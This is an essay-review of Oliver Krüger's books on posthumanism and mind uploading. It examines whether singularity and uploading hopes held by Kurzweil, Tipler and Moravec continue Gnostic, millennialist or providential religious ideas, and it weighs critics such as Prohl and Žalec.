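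The idea of the singularity is older than Kurzweil's books. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design still better ones, and so leave human intelligence far behind. In 1983 the novelist Vernor Vinge compared the result to a black hole, because nobody can see into it from outside. Kurzweil added dates, predicting in 1990 that a conscious computer would appear between 2020 and 2070, and in 1999 that humans and machines would have merged by 2099. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dated the singularity to 2045. By then, he writes, "We will be able to live as long as we want", which he notes is not quite the same as living forever.

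Krüger compares this forecast with Christian prophecies of the end of the world. In both, humanity as we know it ends and a new life begins. Kurzweil lists technical milestones much as the Book of Revelation lists the signs that will come before the last battle. He also expects history to speed up as the goal approaches, which the scholar of religion Ernst Benz considered typical of Christian salvation history. Benz's example was Columbus, who believed that the world would soon end and that India was the last empire of Satan still to be converted. Kurzweil says he knew at five that he would be an inventor, and Krüger describes the 2009 documentary about him, *Transcendent Man*, as a modern legend of a saint.

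Some of these parallels are stronger than others. Every serious forecaster should provide a list of milestones, and Kurzweil grades his old ones, so his predictions can be shown to be wrong in a way that Revelation's cannot. The documentary is better evidence of how he markets the idea than of the idea itself. The expectation that salvation is near is a stronger parallel, because it gives people a personal reason to believe the forecast.

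Krüger concedes several differences. Kurzweil and his allies usually appeal to calculations rather than revelation. Christian writers describe the New Jerusalem in detail, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil say that nobody can see past the singularity, though Kurzweil goes on to describe intelligence filling the universe. In the Christian and Jewish traditions, God judges how people have lived, while the singularity offers immortality to everyone alive. The closest religious match Krüger finds is a Universalist declaration of 1803, which promised that God would finally restore "the whole family of mankind". Kurzweil grew up as a Unitarian, but Krüger warns against making much of this because, he says, all the other posthumanist authors also expect immortality for everyone. His own book contains two exceptions. Minsky thought that only the rich could afford immortality at first, and Tipler excludes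 the incorrigibly evil.

### Forecasts and their dates

Pattie Maes, a professor at MIT, noticed in the early 1990s that many of her male colleagues hoped to upload their brains. She collected their predictions and presented them in a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Krüger reports that almost all of these colleagues expected the technology to arrive within their lifetimes, when they would be around 70, however old they were when they made the prediction.

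For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about artificial intelligence. According to Krüger, most of the dates lay 15 to 20 years ahead. The experts' estimates varied just as much as those of journalists and other outsiders, which suggests that expertise had not helped much but doesn't show that any particular date was wrong. Krüger doesn't mention that Armstrong and Sotala also looked for Maes's pattern in their data and did not find it. The results may differ because Maes asked about immortality, where the forecasters had more to lose.

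Krüger believes the religious side of these forecasts gained ground between his two editions. In 2019 he wrote that the idea of history moving towards a religious goal had seemed exotic fifteen years earlier. Tipler remained an outsider, but Kurzweil had adopted his vision of intelligence spreading through the universe until it realizes God. Krüger says Tipler's central idea of cosmic evolution was by then widely accepted, though most of the evidence for this is Kurzweil's fame. More complained that the singularity mixed technological utopia with Christian apocalypse, and Bostrom avoided the word "singularity". Villegas cites a survey by James Hughes in which 62 per cent of transhumanists called themselves atheists or agnostics and 24 per cent religious or spiritual. Tipler's idea of cosmic salvation was therefore probably not central for most transhumanists, although it became so for Kurzweil,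 their best-known author.

In 2019, and again in 2021, Krüger joked about a "Law of Increasing Disappointment", by which the only things growing exponentially in transhumanism are the predictions. This now looks wrong for artificial intelligence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour of a skilled person's work in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. Kurzweil also didn't make bolder predictions in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he kept to 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. His 1999 forecast that hardly anyone would work in factories, farming or transport by 2029 still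 looks far off. But the joke holds up much better for immortality, since uploading has made no comparable progress and nobody has emulated a human brain. Maes's colleagues expected the first superhuman intelligence to solve that problem. It might help a great deal, but somebody would still have to find a way to record a living person's brain in enough detail.

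## Whether uploading continues religious ideas of the soul and salvation

Critics who call mind uploading religious usually compare it either to the old wish to free the soul from the body or to the Christian hope that history is moving towards redemption. Krüger rejects the first comparison. He accepts part of the second, though he thinks most scholars have explained it badly.

### The Gnostic reading

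Moravec became known among European philosophers through a short article that the German art magazine *Kunstforum International* printed in 1996. That year the cultural theorist Hartmut Böhme called him and Minsky Gnostics. According to Böhme, they want to create a "pure" sphere of mind and will cheerfully sacrifice the earth and the body, which they regard as doomed. The philosopher Elisabeth List wrote about Plato in cyberspace. In *Techgnosis* (1998), the Californian author Erik Davis connected the computer's binary logic with the Platonic belief in a higher, mathematical reality behind matter. Slavoj Žižek interpreted the escape from the body as an escape from sex.

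In his 2005 reply, Krüger contrasts posthumanism with Gnosticism. Gnostics taught that a good, unknown god opposes one or more evil beings who made the visible world. They believed that the human mind belongs to the good god and that the body is its prison, so they despised everything physical, especially sexuality. Posthumanists believe none of this. They are materialists who recognise no soul, and they consider the body slow rather than evil. Krüger compares the body to the vinyl record after the compact disc arrived. The record was obsolete but not evil, and people still wanted to keep the old recordings.

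For Gnostics, the better world already exists, whereas Moravec and Tipler expect technology to create it by turning the whole universe into a thinking thing. They measure progress towards it by the amount of information processed. Tipler equates life with information processing, and Minsky complains that football and pop music waste our brains' capacity. Krüger calls this reasoning utilitarian, meaning that it judges everything by its efficiency.

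Krüger's best evidence is what posthumanist writers look forward to after leaving the body. When Tipler's students ask whether there will be sex in heaven, he says that there will, and that each man could have the most beautiful woman "whose existence is logically possible". He also expects the Omega Point to cure unrequited love. Moravec, writing with the novelist Frederik Pohl, promises incredible sex without AIDS, unwanted pregnancy or jealous lovers. Krüger concludes that posthumanism is a vision of "corporeality without a body but not of mind without a body". In this vision, people lose the biological body (*Körper*) but keep and improve their corporeality (*Körperlichkeit*), meaning everything they do and feel as bodily beings. This refutes Žižek's version of the Gnostic reading, at least for Tipler, Moravec and Kurzweil.

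In *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, the Slovenian philosopher Bojan Žalec (2025) doubts that the mind could survive without the body. He distinguishes the body as an object from the lived body, which a person feels from within, and argues that consciousness depends on the lived body and that no computer could hold it. To show that the two differ, he cites people who feel pain in an amputated arm. But this example supports the posthumanists' case, because it shows that someone can feel an arm that no longer exists. A brain emulation might preserve the feeling of a whole body in the same way, although the amputee still has a living brain.

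Žalec poses a greater challenge to Krüger's point about materialism. Like Krüger, he finds dualism in the materialists who believe in uploading, and he calls them monistic "dualists". Their pattern has much of the soul's former role, since it carries the person from one body to another. Saying that they recognise no soul therefore doesn't settle the question. But the belief that a person can outlast the body isn't specific to Gnosis, since Plato and many Christians held it too. Gnosis differs from them by condemning the world, which the posthumanists don't do.

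Krüger's case against calling uploading Gnostic may depend on his narrow definition of Gnosis. He admits that scholars have long disagreed about what Gnosis is, and he defines it by contempt for the world because he thinks this is what his opponents have in mind. This is fair to Böhme, who accuses Minsky and Moravec of such contempt, but less fair to Davis, whose comparison concerns mathematics more than evil. A broader definition would allow Davis's comparison, but it would also count nearly everyone who has believed in an afterlife as a Gnostic. The historian Michael Williams argued in 1996 that even the ancient groups had too little in common for the label to be useful.

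Krüger's later book is harder to reconcile with his reply than the definition is. In 2019 Krüger writes that the posthumanists' simple solution is "Get rid of the flesh!" He says they want to replace whatever resists control, including death, ageing, sexuality and the wilderness outside. People replaced their records because something better had come along, not because they feared them. Here the flesh itself is the problem, which is closer to what Böhme said. But the slogan comes from the journalist Ed Regis, who used it to describe what he called a "hubristic mania", so it is weak evidence of how Moravec or Minsky felt. The two accounts are also more compatible than they first appear, because Moravec wants to keep sex and remove its risks, which someone who thought sex evil would be unlikely to attempt.

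### Progress and providence

The second comparison belongs to a much older argument about whether the modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian belief. In 1920 the historian John Bury denied that it was. He wrote that progress must follow from human nature and society, because if it depended on an outside will it would be Providence. The philosopher Karl Löwith and the theologian Rudolf Bultmann replied that belief in progress had replaced belief in Providence. Believers had once trusted God to foresee and provide for the future, and with the Enlightenment people came to trust history to do so. Löwith and Bultmann considered the idea of progress Christian in origin but anti-Christian in tendency. The historian Reinhart Koselleck later supported this view, known as the secularization thesis, by pointing to a change in vocabulary from the spiritual *profectus* to the worldly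 *progressus*.

Hans Blumenberg, a philosopher at Münster, thought that the thesis attributed a hidden theological meaning to everything modern. He pointed to a difference that should have prevented anyone from turning Christian teaching about the last things into the idea of progress. The Christian teaching concerns an event that breaks into history from outside, while a believer in progress extends into the future something already at work in the present. The key difference is whether people can reach the goal by their own efforts or have to wait for a grace they cannot earn.

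Blumenberg's test gives different results for different posthumanists. Moravec's surgical upload relies entirely on human progress, whereas Tipler's resurrection depends on grace. Kurzweil falls in between, because he extrapolates from curves of computing power, which fits a belief in progress, but uses them to predict a break in history.

Krüger faults both sides, including Bury, Löwith, Bultmann and Blumenberg, for assuming that the theory of progress arose in eighteenth-century France, among enemies of the Church, and spread from there. Bury called the English version a cold reflection of the French one. All four therefore treated theology and secular thought as opposites, whether or not they thought one came from the other. Krüger also complains that nobody had shown from the historical sources how a religious theory became a secular one.

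Krüger argues that Britain and America needed no such change, because religion and progress had never separated there. Johann Valentin Andreae's Protestant utopia *Christianopolis* (1619) already joined religious truth to scientific advance. Protestant theologians such as Johann Heinrich Alsted moved the Millennium, Christ's thousand-year reign on earth, into the future. A verse in the Book of Daniel foretells that knowledge will increase at the end of time, and Puritans then took this to mean that science had to advance before the Millennium could begin. In the eighteenth century Joseph Priestley, David Hartley, Adam Ferguson and Richard Price regarded progress as God's programme, and Priestley thought people had a duty to use their God-given abilities to advance it. The American minister Josiah Strong (1847–1916) saw his country's scientific and economic success as a sign that the Millennium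 would start there, and wrote that "the truths of science are God's truths".

Krüger argues that in the United States, contrary to the usual account, salvation history drove the idea of progress forward rather than losing to it. That explains why Teilhard's Omega Point and a date for the singularity could find an audience among American engineers. In Krüger's view, Tipler and Kurzweil renew persistent patterns of interpreting history, God, humanity and the cosmos that people in the West have used for up to two thousand years. He does not conclude that they have founded a religious philosophy, because they still justify progress by technology. He also notes that Christ plays no part in their account, so it can appeal to both believers and unbelievers.

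This history is the strongest part of Krüger's case against Löwith and Blumenberg, and it explains why the movement began in America, a question he raises himself. But he leaves a gap like the one he finds in others' accounts. He traces the pattern to nineteenth-century preachers and picks it up again with Teilhard and Tipler in the twentieth century, without showing how it passed from Strong's readers to a robotics laboratory in Pittsburgh. He is also sometimes less careful than his own conclusion. He says that a character in *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's 2005 science fiction book, anticipated this conclusion by calling the singularity "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". But that phrase expresses the secularization thesis, which Krüger has just spent several pages arguing against.

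### When resemblance shows borrowing

Some of the borrowing is certain because the borrower names the source, as Tipler does with Teilhard. Krüger's most revealing example is *The Buddha in the Robot* by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, which both Tipler and the transhumanist entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt cite. Tipler offers it as proof that technical progress overcomes religion, but Mori had written that robots can help people to know themselves, and that humans and robots both gain freedom by accepting their limits. Krüger observes that Tipler and Rothblatt find Buddhism compatible with virtual immortality but leave out compassion, which is central to its teaching on salvation. They take from religion what promises more power, and reception history explains this selective reading far better than an undirected cultural pattern would.

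It is harder to judge whether Kurzweil borrowed from Teilhard, because he doesn't use Teilhard's terms. Krüger thinks he took over the exact structure of Teilhard's and Tipler's theories. Teilhard and Kurzweil both start the history of the universe with matter, life and mind, which is weak evidence of borrowing because any author covering the whole history would list these stages in the order they appeared. Both also predict that the cosmos will finally become a single conscious mind. This is much stronger evidence, because nothing in the fossil record or the price of computer chips suggests such an ending. Kurzweil's readiness to associate that mind with God makes it even less likely that he came up with the idea independently.

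Kurzweil advises us to squint at the singularity, as we would at the sun. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares this with Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God lives was too bright for his soul's eye. The likeness is striking, but anyone could arrive at the image from the ordinary experience of looking at the sun. The French moralist La Rochefoucauld wasn't describing God when he said in the seventeenth century that nobody can look steadily at the sun or at death. The parallel shows what kind of awe Kurzweil wants to produce in his readers, but not where he found the idea.

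In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil concedes that his expectations resemble religious ones, but says he began studying technology trends to time his inventions, not to find a substitute for faith. This plausibly explains why he began studying the trends, but not why he expects them to end with the universe waking up. People can also inherit a religious pattern of thought without looking for one, which is roughly Krüger's point.

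Proof that the idea of uploading came from religion would not settle whether it is true. Whether a computer can continue somebody's mind depends on how brains work and what makes someone the same person, not on what medieval Christians hoped for. Priestley, for example, who appears in Krüger's history, believed that progress was God's plan and also isolated oxygen. A belief's origin does matter when the evidence for it is thin, because it may explain why people hold it anyway. That is a reason to check the evidence again, but we should still judge the belief by that evidence. Krüger says that the weak point of these movements is that they claim to be scientific while taking in speculative assumptions from religion and philosophy. Such assumptions are a problem because they are speculative, whatever their source. Tipler's belief that there is no other intelligent life in the universe would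 be just as shaky if he had got it from an astronomer.

### Whether to call it a religion

Krüger does not ask whether transhumanism and posthumanism are religions, because their followers range from Christians to fierce critics of all religion. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson reads transhumanism as a new religious movement, while William Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion and himself a transhumanist, expects it to overcome religion. Krüger rejects both views, arguing that they are convincing only if one ignores how varied the movement is.

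Variety is a poor reason to deny that something is a religion, though, since Christianity includes groups as different as Quakers and Catholics. Krüger is also closer to Tirosh-Samuelson than he suggests. In an essay on the secularization thesis, she treats these movements as an example of a "post-secular" age, in which religion has returned to public life and people give religious meaning to supposedly secular technology. She too rejects the idea that science and religion must conflict. They disagree mainly about whether to use the word "religion", and that depends on how one defines it.

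Inken Prohl, a scholar of religion at Heidelberg, presses Krüger on this in her 2023 review of the German edition. She argues that the debate over progress leads back to the question he wanted to avoid, and that it is exhausting as long as nobody defines "religion" and "secularization". She defines religions as imagining something otherworldly and drawing their authority from it. By that definition, she counts the posthumanist visions as religious, because superintelligence, a collective superhuman mind and the Omega Point are all otherworldly.

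Prohl's definition has the advantage of making the question answerable, but the answer varies from writer to writer. Tipler's God at the end of time is clearly otherworldly. Minsky's brain of replacement chips would sit inside a skull and need electricity, and calling it otherworldly stretches the term to cover any machine that doesn't exist yet. Krüger was therefore right to avoid a single verdict, though this difference between the writers is a better reason than the one he gave.

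Prohl thinks the diagnosis would also explain why people have not resisted artificial intelligence more. She hypothesizes that a link to old hopes of salvation protects these visions from criticism, but she does not test this. People have also accepted smartphones with little resistance, though smartphones promise no salvation. Prohl is more persuasive about the posthumanists' attitude to women. Krüger says he doesn't mean to call them misogynists, and Prohl asks what else they could be. She traces their love of control to a masculine ideal, and adds that religions of salvation usually turn away from the body and from other people, which their cultures associate with women. Tipler doesn't turn away from the body, but his heaven, which gives each man a woman made to order, still supports her charge of misogyny.

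Sarah Perez and Bastiaan van Rijn (2022), in *Oliver Krüger, Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, disagree with Prohl about what is missing. They find Krüger's refusal convincing and don't think the question very important, but they regret that in 2019, to reach a wider audience, he shortened a discussion from the 2004 edition. There he had used posthumanism to challenge a basic assumption of sociology, that religion and science have become separate systems with separate tasks. Posthumanists hope to get immortality, which people usually leave to religion, from medicine and computing. Perez and van Rijn would like scholars to take up this discussion again and compare posthumanism with groups such as the Raelians, who also rely on science and technology. The comparison would be useful because it would show which features posthumanism shares with an organised religion and which it lacks.

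Many transhumanists, including More and Bostrom, dislike comparisons between uploading and religious salvation, and traditional theologians often dislike them just as much. As Krüger has pointed out, the two sides need each other because each defines itself in contrast to the other. Christian and Mormon transhumanists see no conflict between transhumanism and religion, which makes that contrast harder for both sides to maintain.

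### Wounded pride and the defence of death

Inherited patterns explain why the promise sounds familiar. Krüger explains its appeal through Günther Anders's "Promethean shame", the sense of being inferior to our own machines. He counts this shame as the last of four blows to human pride, following a list by the philosopher Johannes Rohbeck. Copernicus moved us out of the centre of the universe, Darwin made us animals, Freud showed that we are not masters of our own minds, and then our machines outdid us. In Krüger's account, posthumanism promises to undo all four. Life on earth becomes central again because it has to save the cosmos from heat death. Our animal origins cease to matter once we have produced superintelligence and merged with it, and the merger gives us command of our minds and a share in the machines' perfection. The scheme fits Kurzweil and Tipler better than Moravec, because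 readers who feel inferior to machines will find little comfort in his prediction that machines will soon displace humanity. Krüger also has no evidence from the movement's followers that injured pride drew them to it.

Krüger ends the book by siding against posthumanism. The alternative, he writes, is the uncomfortable acceptance of imperfection, ageing and death. He also argues that machines are deficient, rather than humans. In his view, a machine lacks possibilities because it has exactly the parts it needs for its purpose, while people are open and have more possibilities than they need. He follows the sociologist Dietmar Kamper, for whom choosing mortality means choosing the freedom to remain human.

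This is hard to reconcile with his promise to give no philosophical verdict. A historian may have opinions about death, but Krüger presents his as the answer to the movement he has been describing, and he argues for it less carefully than he treats Puritan theology. His account of what machines can do is also dated. He wrote in 2019 that nobody knew how to get from specialised programs to a universal problem solver, but a single language model now writes software, proves theorems and discusses novels. The link he draws between freedom and death is weaker still. If people are valuable because they always have further possibilities, it is odd to defend death, which ends all of them. More's proposal of a life without a fixed limit would seem to preserve more of them. Krüger could answer that an uploaded person would live in a world somebody else had programmed. That is a serious worry about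 freedom, but an objection to living in a computer isn't an argument for dying.
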